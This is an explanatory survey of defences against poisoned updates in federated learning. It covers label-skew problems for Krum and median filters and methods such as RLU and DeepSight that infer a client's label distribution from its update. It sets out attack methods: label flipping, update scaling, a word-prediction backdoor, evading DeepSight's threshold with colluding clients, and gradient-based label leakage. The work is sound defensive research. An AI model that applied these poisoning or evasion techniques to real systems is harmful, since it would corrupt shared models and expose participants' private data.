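# Inferring a federated learning client's training data from its model update to detect malicious clients

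## Federated learning, poisoned updates and uneven data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on the data of many separate parties without gathering that data in one place. For example, phones can jointly train a keyboard's next-word predictor while messages stay on each phone, and hospitals can jointly train a diagnostic model while patient records stay at each hospital. Each party, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016).

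The server cannot check the clients' training data because it never sees it. An attacker who controls a client can train on corrupted data, or skip training and send a made-up update. In one family of defences, the server estimates from each update what data the client trained on, and uses the estimate to decide whether the client is suspicious.

### One round of training

At the start of a round the server picks some of the clients and sends each of them the current global model, a long list of parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ then trains its copy on its own $n_k$ examples by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss (the measure of the model's error) gives, for each parameter, how fast the error grows as that parameter increases. Training therefore moves every parameter a small step the other way:

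$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $b$ is a small batch of examples and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For example, a model with a single parameter $w$ might predict $wx$ for an input $x$, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$. If $w=1$ and the example is $x=2$, $y=6$, the model predicts 2 and the gradient is $(2-6)\times 2=-8$. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ rises to 1.8 and the prediction to 3.6.

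The client repeats this over all its batches, often for several passes, and returns its trained model $w^k_{t+1}$. The server averages the returned models, weighting each by the client's number of examples, where $n$ is the total for the round:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

The difference $\delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$ is the client's model update (0.8 in the one-parameter example). Since the weights add up to one, averaging the models is the same as adding the average update to the old global model. Many security papers weight all clients equally. *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) does so because a malicious client could lie about how much data it has.

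Most of the models in this literature are classifiers. Their last layer, the output layer, has one neuron per class, and each neuron produces a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If a picture gets scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the picture is labeled as a dog, training pushes the dog score up and the other two down, so changes in the output layer contain some information about a client's labels.

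Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients when each client's examples resemble a random sample of all the data. McMahan and colleagues expected that real clients' data would not be IID, since a phone's data reflect one person's habits. Label skew, where the share of each class differs between clients, is the kind of unevenness that matters most here. In *BoBa*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) give the example of kangaroos, which appear almost only in photos from Australia or zoos.

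Researchers often create the skew artificially. In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) sorted the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset by label, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, so most clients held only two of the ten digits. A client with 3s and 8s will send quite different updates from a client with 1s and 4s, even though both are honest.

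### Ways to poison the model

Attackers have different goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack makes the model give an answer the attacker has chosen when an input contains a certain trigger, without changing its behaviour on other inputs. Attackers also differ in how much of the client they control, which determines the methods they can use.

Label flipping is the simplest poisoning attack. The attacker leaves the inputs as they are and changes their labels. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) uses a common recipe in which label $y$ out of $C$ classes becomes $(C-1)-y$, so that among ten digits every 0 becomes a 9 and every 1 an 8. The client then trains normally, so its update is a real training result based on false labels.

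Backdoor data work similarly but more selectively. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier that labels cars with a racing stripe as birds, and a word predictor that completes "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker mixes the poisoned examples with ordinary ones to keep the model accurate on other inputs. Rieger and colleagues point out that a high share of poisoned examples plants the backdoor firmly but makes the update unusual, while a low share hides the backdoor but lets the honest majority's updates erase it.

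An attacker who controls the client's software can also scale the update. With $N$ equally weighted clients, averaging divides each update by $N$, so the attacker multiplies by $N$ first. Late in training, the honest updates mostly cancel one another, so the new global model is close to the attacker's own. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that one client in one round could bring the global model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, they needed 8 malicious clients to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, compared with 400 when using poisoned data alone.

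Finally, the attacker can compute an update by formula, with no corresponding dataset. These updates may be random noise, or an honest update with every sign reversed. Subtler versions require knowledge of the other clients. One that Malkani tests takes the average honest update and shifts every number in it by a fixed multiple of the honest clients' standard deviation, which keeps the fake within their natural spread.

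### Why outlier filters reject the wrong client

Plain averaging does not protect against any of this. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single malicious client who knows the other updates can make any fixed weighted average equal any vector it chooses. ("Byzantine" means that a participant may behave arbitrarily.) The client subtracts the other clients' weighted updates from the vector it wants, divides the result by its own weight in the average, and sends that as its update. The standard response is to replace the average with a rule less sensitive to outliers.

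The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and keeps the middle value. The trimmed mean drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps one whole update and throws the others away. If at most $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, Krum gives client $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \delta_i - \delta_j \rVert^2$$

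where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\delta_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the round's result.

The proof behind Krum assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, clustered around the true gradient. Label skew breaks that assumption, as a made-up example with ten clients shows. Suppose each update has only three numbers, which measure how far it moves the model towards recognising common classes, recognising rare classes, and a backdoor. Clients 1 to 8 are honest and hold mostly common classes. Client 9 is honest and holds only rare ones. Client 10 is malicious and has kept its update similar to most of the others.

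| Client | Update (common, rare, backdoor) | Distance from the average | Krum score ($f=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | (1.2, 0, 0) | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 3, 4 | (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 5, 6 | (1, 0.2, 0) | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 7, 8 | (1, −0.2, 0) | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 9 (honest, rare classes) | (0, 1, 0) | 1.27 | 13.45 |
| 10 (malicious) | (1, 0, 0.1) | 0.17 | 0.35 |

A filter that removes the update farthest from the average removes client 9. Krum does worse because client 10 has the lowest score, so its update becomes the new global step. The median is (1, 0, 0). This erases the backdoor, which in this toy case is in a coordinate that no other client changes, but it also erases everything client 9's update would have contributed about the rare classes.

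Real experiments show the same losses even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit was rarer than the one before, with 20 clients, all honest. When the data was split unevenly among clients, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. They attributed the lower scores to the model learning only the two or three most common digits. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) reports a larger gap on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes. When clients sent a single gradient per round, the accuracy of Krum and the median fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing, while averaging and the trimmed mean stayed around 80%.

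Malkani's tests on real hospital data are useful because artificial splits may exaggerate the problem. In a heart-disease dataset from four hospitals, the Swiss hospital, which had 30 training patients, sent the most distant updates, and the unweighted robust rules gave it between 0.49 and 0.66 of an equal share of influence. Its small size was not the reason, and on skin-lesion images from six centres the outlier was the largest centre, with over half of the images. Krum gave that centre no influence, and balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) was 23.2%, compared with 49.6% under plain averaging.

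Some robust rules remain useful despite these problems. Centered clipping, which shrinks distant updates instead of discarding them, reduced the performance of Malkani's skin-lesion model by only 0.2 points. Crude attacks can also stand out even when data is heavily skewed. Li and colleagues found that sign-flipped and noisy updates were much further from normal training than updates from honest clients with uneven data. They argue that an attacker must either send something drastic and risk exposure, or do little damage. That argument is persuasive for untargeted attacks but weaker for backdoors, which need to change the model's answers on only a few inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their backdoor easier to plant, because honest updates were widely scattered and a malicious one close to the global model fell in the densest region.

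Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a fix called bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups of $s$ and applies the robust rule to the group averages. These averages resemble one another more than the individual updates do, but the share of contaminated inputs can grow by a factor of $s$. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) lists the resulting loss of tolerance to malicious clients and the extra computation as drawbacks of such fixes. Bucketing also doesn't help the server identify which client is malicious.

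### Asking what data could explain an update

An update may be far from the others because the client's data are unusual or because the client is attacking, among other reasons, and the filters above measure only the distance. Jiang and colleagues argue that not knowing the clients' data distributions is a key reason why backdoor detection does badly under label skew. Their method, like others of this kind, estimates what data could have produced an update before judging it. If the server could tell that client 9 had trained only on rare classes, it would have an innocent explanation for the distance. It could also compare client 10 with clients whose data look the same, which would make a small deviation easier to see.

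A server can try to estimate several things about the data behind an update:

- The label proportions, meaning the share of the client's examples in each class.
- How concentrated the data are on a few labels. A strong backdoor needs many examples with the same target label, and this is the sign DeepSight looks for.
- How similar the data are to those of other clients, so that like can be set against like.
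- How stable the estimate is over time, on the theory that an honest client's data seldom change abruptly from round to round.
- Whether any plausible dataset exists that would have produced the update. For random noise there may be none.

Each of these could come from an honest client as well as a malicious one. Client 9's data, for example, are also concentrated on a few labels. Some attacks also leave nothing suspicious in the data. In the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, malicious clients copy the update of one honest client, so the data behind it are good. The harm comes from counting that client several times. With 5 such copies among 25 clients on unevenly split data, accuracy fell to 37.33% under Krum, compared with 92.73% under plain averaging. The approach also requires the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents by using cryptography to reveal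 only their sum.

### How the experiments measure success

Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the global model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, which Rieger and colleagues call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. This rate can be above zero even in a clean model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to use poisoned data alone to plant a backdoor that would make the model classify marked images as birds. The attack failed, but its success rate was still 10%, the rate expected from random prediction.

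Other measures evaluate the filter itself. Precision is the share of rejected clients that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious clients that the filter rejects. A false positive is an honest client that the filter rejects. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and a filter rejects 12 clients, 8 of them malicious, its precision is 67%, its recall is 80%, and 4 of the 90 honest clients are false positives.

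A defense can fail despite high recall, and its precision can make the failure visible. In Rieger and colleagues' word-prediction test, 10 of the 100 clients were malicious, and Krum had a precision of 9.1%. Krum keeps one update and rejects the other 99, so 9 of the rejected updates were malicious. That is a recall of 90%, but the one update Krum kept came from the tenth attacker.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) treats precision as less critical in practice than recall when most clients are honest. That is reasonable if honest clients are interchangeable, since the model can spare a few of them. Under label skew, however, an honest client wrongly flagged as malicious may be the only one with examples of some class.

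## How an update reveals the labels behind it

Training moves each class's output-layer weights by an amount that depends on how many examples of that class the client holds. Under simple conditions, the server can calculate the exact number of examples in each class from the update. Real training seldom meets those conditions, so later methods estimate the counts instead. Many of these methods come from research on privacy attacks, in which the server is the adversary, but a server looking for malicious clients can do the same calculations.

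### One example

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Let $z_s$ be the output of the neuron for class $s$, and $p_s$ the probability that softmax computes from it. If the correct class is $c$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_r e^{z_r}$$

A small increase in $z_s$ raises the last term at the rate $p_s$. If $s$ is the correct class, it also lowers the first term at a rate of 1. The gradient at the neuron is therefore

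$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_s} = p_s - y_s$$

where $y_s$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the gradient is negative for the correct class and positive for every other class. For the earlier dog picture, with probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse, the gradients are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09.

The client doesn't send these numbers, but the changes to the output layer's parameters contain them. Each neuron in that layer computes $z_s = \sum_i W_{s,i}\,o_i + \beta_s$, where the features $o_i$ are the outputs of the layer below, $W_{s,i}$ are the neuron's weights and $\beta_s$ is its bias. The gradient is $(p_s - y_s)\,o_i$ for a weight and $p_s - y_s$ for the bias. Many networks pass their features through ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A weight gradient then can't have the opposite sign to $p_s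 - y_s$, so only the correct class has negative weight gradients.

Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, used this rule to read the label of a single example from its gradient. If features can be negative, their method looks for the one class whose weight gradients point the opposite way from all the others. Across 1,000 runs with untrained networks, it recovered every label on MNIST, CIFAR-100's small photos and a set of faces of 5,749 people. An earlier method, which searched for the picture and its label together, recovered between 79.1% and 89.9% of the labels. The perfect score follows from the algebra, but the method requires a separate gradient for each example, and a client's update mixes the gradients of many.

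### Many examples

If a client takes one plain gradient step on all its examples at once, its update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, with the sign reversed. The server can recover the gradient by dividing the update by the learning rate and reversing the sign, as Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) confirmed in *Federated Art Chase*. In the earlier one-parameter model, for example, an update of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.1 give a gradient of −8.

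Jiang and colleagues then add up the weight gradients of each class and reverse the sign, which gives every class a score:

$$I_s = -\sum_i \nabla W_{s,i} = \sum_j (y_{j,s} - p_{j,s})\,O_j$$

Here $j$ runs over the client's examples and $O_j$ is the sum of example $j$'s features. An example of class $s$ raises the class score, and an example of any other class lowers it. (If the client averages the gradient over its examples instead of summing it, the server first multiplies by their number.) When all examples have the same feature sum $O$, the number of examples in class $s$ is

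$$n_s = \frac{I_s}{O} + \sum_j p_{j,s}$$

For instance, a client might have ten examples, seven of class A, two of class B and one of class C. The model is untrained and gives every class a probability of 1/3, so its predicted probabilities for each class add up to 10/3 across the ten examples. The features of each example sum to 2.

| Class | True count | Class score | Count from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
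| A | 7 | 2 × (7 − 3.33) = 7.33 | 7.33/2 + 3.33 = 7 |
| B | 2 | 2 × (2 − 3.33) = −2.67 | −2.67/2 + 3.33 = 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 × (1 − 3.33) = −4.67 | −4.67/2 + 3.33 = 1 |

The sign of a class's score no longer always shows whether the class is present. With ReLU features, a positive score still proves that it is, but B and C are also present and have negative scores.

The formula also depends on the model's predictions, which the server cannot see because it doesn't have the client's examples. For an untrained model, 1/3 is a good guess. But if the predictions already add up to the true counts of 7, 2 and 1, every class score is zero. The formula still holds, since 0/2 + 7 = 7, but the 7 comes entirely from the unseen predictions. A server that still assumed 1/3 would infer 3.33 examples of each class. Even an inaccurate model can produce these zeros, such as one that ignores the picture and always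 answers 70% A, 20% B and 10% C.

These counts reflect the labels the client trained on, even if those labels are wrong. If a malicious client relabels seven cats as dogs, the server counts them as seven dogs. A fabricated update also produces counts, and they can look almost reasonable. Reversing every sign in the update above changes the class scores to −7.33, 2.67 and 4.67, from which the server would infer −0.33 examples of A, 4.67 of B and 5.67 of C. A negative count is impossible, but this one is small enough to be mistaken for an estimation error.

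### What distorts the counts

When a client takes several local steps, each step changes the model that computes the next gradient. Suppose the client above takes a second step on the same data, and its predictions now add up to 5, 2.8 and 2.2 for the three classes. The new class scores are 4, −1.6 and −2.4. If the server averages the two steps and still assumes predictions of 1/3, it infers 6.2, 2.3 and 1.6 examples. These estimates rank the classes correctly but make the client's data look more even than they are. Jiang and colleagues rely on this ranking, expecting classes with more examples to keep higher scores when gradients accumulate.

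Adam, a common adaptive alternative to plain gradient descent, scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. On the first step, this scaling almost completely cancels the gradient's size, so every parameter moves by about the learning rate. The weights of class A would rise and those of B and C would fall by the same amount, which hides the difference between two examples and one. Perifanis and Pavlidis let clients train with Adam in their ordinary federated runs, but they tested label recovery on single steps of plain gradient descent.

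The formula is less accurate when the feature sums differ between examples. If the two examples of class B have features summing to 4 instead of 2, the average feature sum is 2.4, and the formula gives 5.8, 3.3 and 0.8 examples. *EC-LDA* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on graph neural networks, which classify items connected in a network, such as linked web pages. Its error measure fell from 4.37 to 0.03 as the variance of the feature sums fell by a factor of more than 10,000. The paper's attack uses this effect by having a malicious server shrink the model's parameters before sending it out, which makes the features nearly equal. An honest server can avoid part of the problem by using the gradients of the biases, which don't contain the features.

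If a well-trained model gives each of the ten examples a probability of 98% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others, the bias gradients are 33 times smaller than in the untrained model. With the sign reversed, they are 0.11, −0.04 and −0.07, in the same proportions as before. An example that the model confidently gets wrong changes the sum for its class by nearly 1, far more than the other nine combined.

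Researchers first adapted the formula to several local steps. As Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) explain in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, the method of *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) runs artificial inputs through both the global model and the client's returned model, then assumes that average predictions and features changed linearly between the two models. The exact count of each label remained harder to recover than the list of classes. With two local steps on CIFAR-10, *GDBR* (2024) reports recovering 97.5% of the classes but only 69.0% of the individual labels.

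### RLU: simulating the steps the server cannot see

Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, dealt with trained models and several local steps together. Their method, RLU, replaces the guess of 1/3 with a measurement. The server runs a small labeled dataset of its own through the global model and estimates $S_{r,s}$, the average probability that the model gives to class $s$ when the true class is $r$. Chen and Vikalo call this the "erroneous confidence". For one step on a batch of $B$ examples, the expected change in the bias of class $s$ is

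$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \beta_s] = \frac{\eta}{B}\Big(n_s \sum_{r \neq s} S_{s,r} \;-\; \sum_{r \neq s} n_r S_{r,s}\Big)$$

The first term is the upward push from examples of class $s$, which is stronger when the model assigns them a lower probability of being $s$. The second is the downward push from examples of other classes to which the model assigns some probability of being $s$. In the worked example every $S$ is 1/3, and the bracket for class A is 7 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = 3.67, exactly half the class score. The server solves the equations for all classes together by least squares, choosing the non-negative counts that add up to the batch size and best fit the observed bias changes.

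With several local steps, the server can measure the erroneous confidence at the start, from the global model, and at the end, from the returned one. The values in between are unknown, so the server simulates them:

1. It starts with a guess of the label counts, obtained by solving the equations with the average of the start and end values.
2. It uses the guess to predict how the first local step changes the model's outputs, and from these computes the next erroneous confidence.
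3. It repeats this until the last step and compares the simulated final value with the measured one.
4. It corrects the counts and runs the simulation again. Chen and Vikalo found five repetitions enough.

They divided four image datasets among ten clients: SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They created label skew with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random proportions. Smaller values of its parameter $\alpha$ produce more skew. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for SVHN and CIFAR-10 and to 0.1 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and used batches of 32 to 256 examples.

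On untrained models, RLU recovered at least 99.6% of labels after one local epoch and at least 90% after ten. Its accuracy did not fall when clients' labels were skewed. On CIFAR-10 it was 96.1% at $\alpha = 0.05$, a highly skewed split, and 93.1% at $\alpha = 5$, a more even one. The accuracy of an older method, iLRG, fell from 82.0% on the most even split to 44.9% on the most uneven. This matters for detection because clients with unusual data are the most important to check. RLU also worked with momentum, where each step carries over part of the previous ones. At a momentum of 0.9 it recovered 88.2% to 92.8% of labels, depending on the dataset, but its formulas do not cover the Adam optimizer.

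RLU recovered labels less accurately as the global model improved. Once the model had reached 90% training accuracy, RLU recovered 75.6% of labels on SVHN, 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 72.6% on CIFAR-100, still well above the older methods' results. The server's own dataset can be small, since cutting it from 100 examples per class to five lowered RLU's accuracy by at most 3.1 points.

Zhu and colleagues are more sceptical, objecting that RLU assumes the same batch at every local step. They conclude that label inference performs poorly with several local epochs and batches of more than about 50. However, RLU was not among the nine attacks they ran, and its results with batches of 64 and 256 seem to contradict their conclusion. Part of the disagreement may come from different uses of the word "epoch". In Chen and Vikalo's equations, a local epoch processes one batch, so ten epochs amount to ten steps.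 A client with 1,000 examples and batches of 64 takes 16 steps in one pass through its data, and 160 in ten passes. Chen and Vikalo's results therefore provide little evidence about clients that train for that long.

### A test on a very accurate model

Perifanis and Pavlidis published the most recent measurements in October 2026. Their model, an image network that already classified ten kinds of sketches with 97.5% accuracy, is more accurate than any of those in the RLU figures above. Clients trained only its output layer, and each client in the label-recovery tests took one plain gradient step.

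In the first test, the client had one sketch each of a line, a circle, a square, a triangle and a star. Choosing the five classes with the most negative bias gradients found four of them but picked "sun" instead of the line, because the model had confidently mistaken the triangle for a line, which pushed the line's gradient just above zero. Perifanis and Pavlidis then scored every possible set of five classes, adding a small bonus for large weight gradients, and found all five. This worked only when the weight of the bonus was between about 0.0008 and 0.019. They calculated that range using the correct answer, which a server would not have.

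In the second test, the server estimated how many training sketches belonged to each class. It averaged the gradients of 96 public sketches of each class and looked for the mixture of these averages that best matched the observed gradient. For one client with eight sketches, it recovered seven labels, or 87.5%, only 7.5 percentage points above the 80.0% from guessing an equal number for every class. When the server saw only the combined update of five or ten clients, accuracy was 75.0%, which is worse than guessing.

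Perifanis and Pavlidis made the test deliberately hard. For every private sketch, they picked the one with the highest loss out of 128 candidates, so a few confident mistakes dominated the gradients, while the public sketches were mostly easy. A client with typical data would have fewer such mistakes, though its gradients would also be smaller. The 87.5% result is a rough indication at best because it comes from only eight sketches from one client. But the test shows that high accuracy on untrained models may not last until the end of training, when an attacker's scaled update does the most damage.

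The server again inferred which classes were present more accurately than how many examples each class had. With two or more clients, it never assigned an example to either of the two classes that no client held. This helps detection methods that don't need exact proportions. For example, Jiang and colleagues ask only whether a client has enough examples of each class, and Rieger and colleagues' DeepSight checks how concentrated the labels are.

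### Learning from imitated clients

A server can also infer labels without the output-layer equations. *Whispers of Data* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that a model usually does better on classes it has seen often. The server tests each returned model on public data, class by class, and tracks the results over many rounds. It also creates virtual clients with known label distributions to learn which distributions lead to which results.

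The server first estimates how much data the real client has by training a virtual client on public data and doubling or halving the amount until its gradient matches the real client's in size. Next, it creates many virtual clients with about that much data and different label distributions, some even and some skewed. These clients train from the global model in each round, but the server leaves their updates out of the average. Each virtual client produces a table of its accuracy by round and class. The server trains an inference model, a neural network designed for sequences, to predict a client's label distribution from its table. Finally, it applies the model to the real client's table to predict that client's label distribution.

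Ma and colleagues used 1,200 virtual clients with 3,000 to 5,000 examples each. They trained the inference model on 900 of the clients and tested it on the other 300. Besides MNIST, they used Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), FER2013 (facial expressions) and AG-News (news articles in four categories). The table gives the total error, which is the sum of the absolute errors over all classes. For example, if a client's true label proportions are 70%, 20% and 10% and the estimate is 60%, 30% and 10%, the total error is 0.2. The baseline is a 2024 method by Dai and colleagues that uses output-layer gradients. In the skewed columns, $\alpha$ is 0.5, except for AG-News, where it is 0.1.

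| Dataset | Skewed: virtual clients | Skewed: Dai et al. | Even: virtual clients | Even: Dai et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.081 | 0.092 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.063 | 0.085 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| FER2013 | 0.097 | 0.414 | not tested | not tested |
| AG-News | 0.060 | 0.152 | 0.063 | 0.049 |

The method from Ma and colleagues has an advantage on skewed data, especially on FER2013. They write that it is clearly better on every measure, but their results on evenly distributed data don't support this. The method also tolerates noise that clients add to protect their privacy. Total error rose only to about 0.25 when the noise was strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy to 50.46%.

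To detect malicious clients this way, the server needs to observe the same client over many rounds, so an attacker who appears only once leaves too little to analyse. The test clients were also built in the same way as the training clients, with correctly labeled data. An inference model that has never seen flipped labels may give a confident but meaningless answer for a client that uses them. Training some virtual clients on poisoned data might help, but only against the types of attack included in that data. *Fed-Listing* (2026) applies a related idea to graph neural networks, training its inference model on last-layer gradients from simulated federations.

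### Reading labels from predictions

In federated distillation, each client trains its own model, runs it on a shared public dataset and sends the predictions instead of parameters. The other clients learn from these predictions. Clients therefore share no output-layer gradients, but Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) found in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* that the predictions still reveal the label distribution of a client's training data.

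A model trained mostly on a few classes leans towards them even when they are wrong. Shi and colleagues trained one on a version of CIFAR-10 with many cats and trucks, then showed it pictures of horses. On average it gave horse a probability of 0.57, cat 0.22 and truck 0.07. Their estimate is just the average prediction over a public set $D$ with equal numbers of each class:

$$\hat{p}_s = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} p_s(x)$$

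They tested the method with ten clients and averaged the estimates over ten rounds. For strongly skewed CIFAR-10 clients ($\alpha = 0.1$) in a distillation system called DS-FL, the error on the worst class averaged 16 percentage points and the mean error per class was 3 points. Randomly generated distributions had errors of 57 and 15 points. They are a weak baseline, particularly for clients with nearly even data, where guessing 10% for each class would already be close, so the result for skewed clients is more convincing. The estimate also worked about as well when the public images came from CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

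More local training improved this estimate. When clients trained for six epochs per round instead of two, the divergence between the estimated and true distributions (zero for a perfect match) fell from 0.15 to 0.09. With output-layer gradients, by contrast, additional steps blur the counts. Both approaches share the weakness of depending on the model's mistakes. A model that classified every public picture correctly and with full confidence would predict each class in exactly its proportion in the public set, whatever the client had trained on.

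In ordinary federated learning, the server receives the client's whole model, so it can compute these predictions itself and compare them with the counts from the output layer. A mismatch could be informative. If a client labels many triggered pictures as birds, those labels affect the output-layer gradients. But if the backdoor works as intended, the model predicts "bird" only when the trigger is present, so its predictions on clean public pictures may show no excess of birds.

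## DeepSight: measuring how concentrated a client's labels are

DeepSight is a defence against backdoor attacks that Rieger and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt presented in 2022. In every round, the server estimates how concentrated each client's data are on a few labels and groups clients whose data look similar. It rejects any group in which a third or more of the members have suspiciously concentrated labels, then limits the length of the remaining updates and averages them. DeepSight is still a common baseline, for example in *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences.

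DeepSight's server needs no data of its own, whereas Chen and Vikalo's label recovery requires a small labeled dataset and Ma and colleagues' virtual clients require public data. DeepSight assumes an attacker who may fully control just under half of the clients and know exactly how the defence works, but cannot see the honest clients' data or updates.

### Why a strong backdoor needs concentrated labels

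All of a backdoor's poisoned examples share one target label. In a word-prediction model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an attacker might devote half of the training examples to a handful of target words, a concentration that hardly any honest client's text would have.

The attacker can make the labels look more varied by using fewer poisoned examples, but this weakens the backdoor. Scaling the update up would restore its strength, so DeepSight also limits the length of updates. The attacker can also plant several backdoors with different targets, but the model has to change more to learn them, so the update is already long before any scaling, and the limit weakens it.

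Rieger and colleagues conclude that an attacker facing a limit on the length of its update needs to poison at least 20% of its training data. This figure comes from intrusion-detection models for three smart-home devices and could be quite different for other tasks. DeepSight's premise that a malicious client's labels are concentrated fails if a backdoor can work with much less poisoned data or with many target labels.

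The premise also applies only to backdoors. An attacker might instead swap two labels, so that every 0 becomes a 9 and every 9 becomes a 0. The client's data would still have the same number of different labels, so the swap should not increase the concentration that DeepSight measures.

### Update energy

As the $p-y$ formula shows, training moves the parameters of each output neuron by an amount that depends on the client's labels. DeepSight measures the total movement of each neuron, ignoring its direction. For class $s$, the update energy is

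$$E_s = |\Delta\beta_s| + \sum_i |\Delta W_{s,i}|$$

where $\Delta\beta_s$ and $\Delta W_{s,i}$ are the changes in the neuron's bias and weights between the global model and the client's model. The server then squares each energy and divides it by the sum of the squares over all $P$ classes. The result is the normalized update energy, or NEUP:

$$\text{NEUP}_s = \frac{E_s^2}{\sum_{r=1}^{P} E_r^2}$$

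A client's NEUPs add up to one, so clients with long and short updates can be compared. Similar NEUPs suggest similar label proportions, but the estimate is rough. For example, the client in the earlier example has seven examples of class A, two of B and one of C, and its untrained model predicts each class with probability 1/3. If all ten examples have the same features, one gradient step gives energies in the ratio 11 to 4 to 7, and NEUPs of 0.65, 0.09 and 0.26.

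Class C has half as many examples as B but slightly more than three times its NEUP, because NEUP uses absolute values. The predictions for each class add up to 3.33, and C's example count is further below that than B's, so C's neuron moves further downward. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the sign.

The problem shrinks as the number of classes grows. With 50,000 words and 1,000 training examples, the untrained model's predictions for each word add up to about 0.02 across all the examples. Training therefore pushes the neuron for a word that never occurs down by about 0.02, and the neuron for a word that occurs ten times up by about 9.98. So the energies follow the word counts closely, at least at the start of training.

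### Counting the Threshold Exceedings

To measure concentration, the server counts how many of a client's NEUPs are above a threshold set by the client's own largest NEUP:

$$\text{threshold} = \max\!\left(0.01,\ \frac{1}{P}\right) \times \max_s \text{NEUP}_s$$

Rieger and colleagues call this count the Threshold Exceedings. A low count means that a few neurons account for most of the movement. NEUPs contain squared energies, so a 1% threshold counts any neuron whose energy is more than a tenth of the largest. With ten classes, the threshold is 10%, and a neuron is counted if its energy is more than about 32% of the largest. The table shows three made-up clients in a ten-class problem.

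| Client | Energies | Largest NEUP | Threshold | Exceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, varied data | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 8 |
| Malicious, one target class | 10, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.746 | 0.075 | 1 |
| Honest, two classes | 10, 9, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.469 | 0.047 | 2 |

The server labels a client suspicious if its count falls below half the median count of all clients. If the median is 8, the boundary is 4, so the server flags both the malicious client (count 1) and the honest specialist with two classes (count 2).

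With an honest majority, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest counts, but attackers can still lower it considerably. Suppose six honest clients have counts of 3, 5, 8, 8, 9 and 9. Their median is 8 and the boundary is 4, so a client with a count of 2 would be suspicious. If five malicious clients join, each with a count of 2, the median of all eleven is 3 and the boundary drops to 1.5, so none of the five is suspicious.

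The threshold also involves a trade-off. Lowering it raises every client's count, but poisoned updates gain more because most of an honest update's neurons are already above the threshold, so DeepSight misses more attackers. Raising it lowers honest clients' counts and produces false positives.

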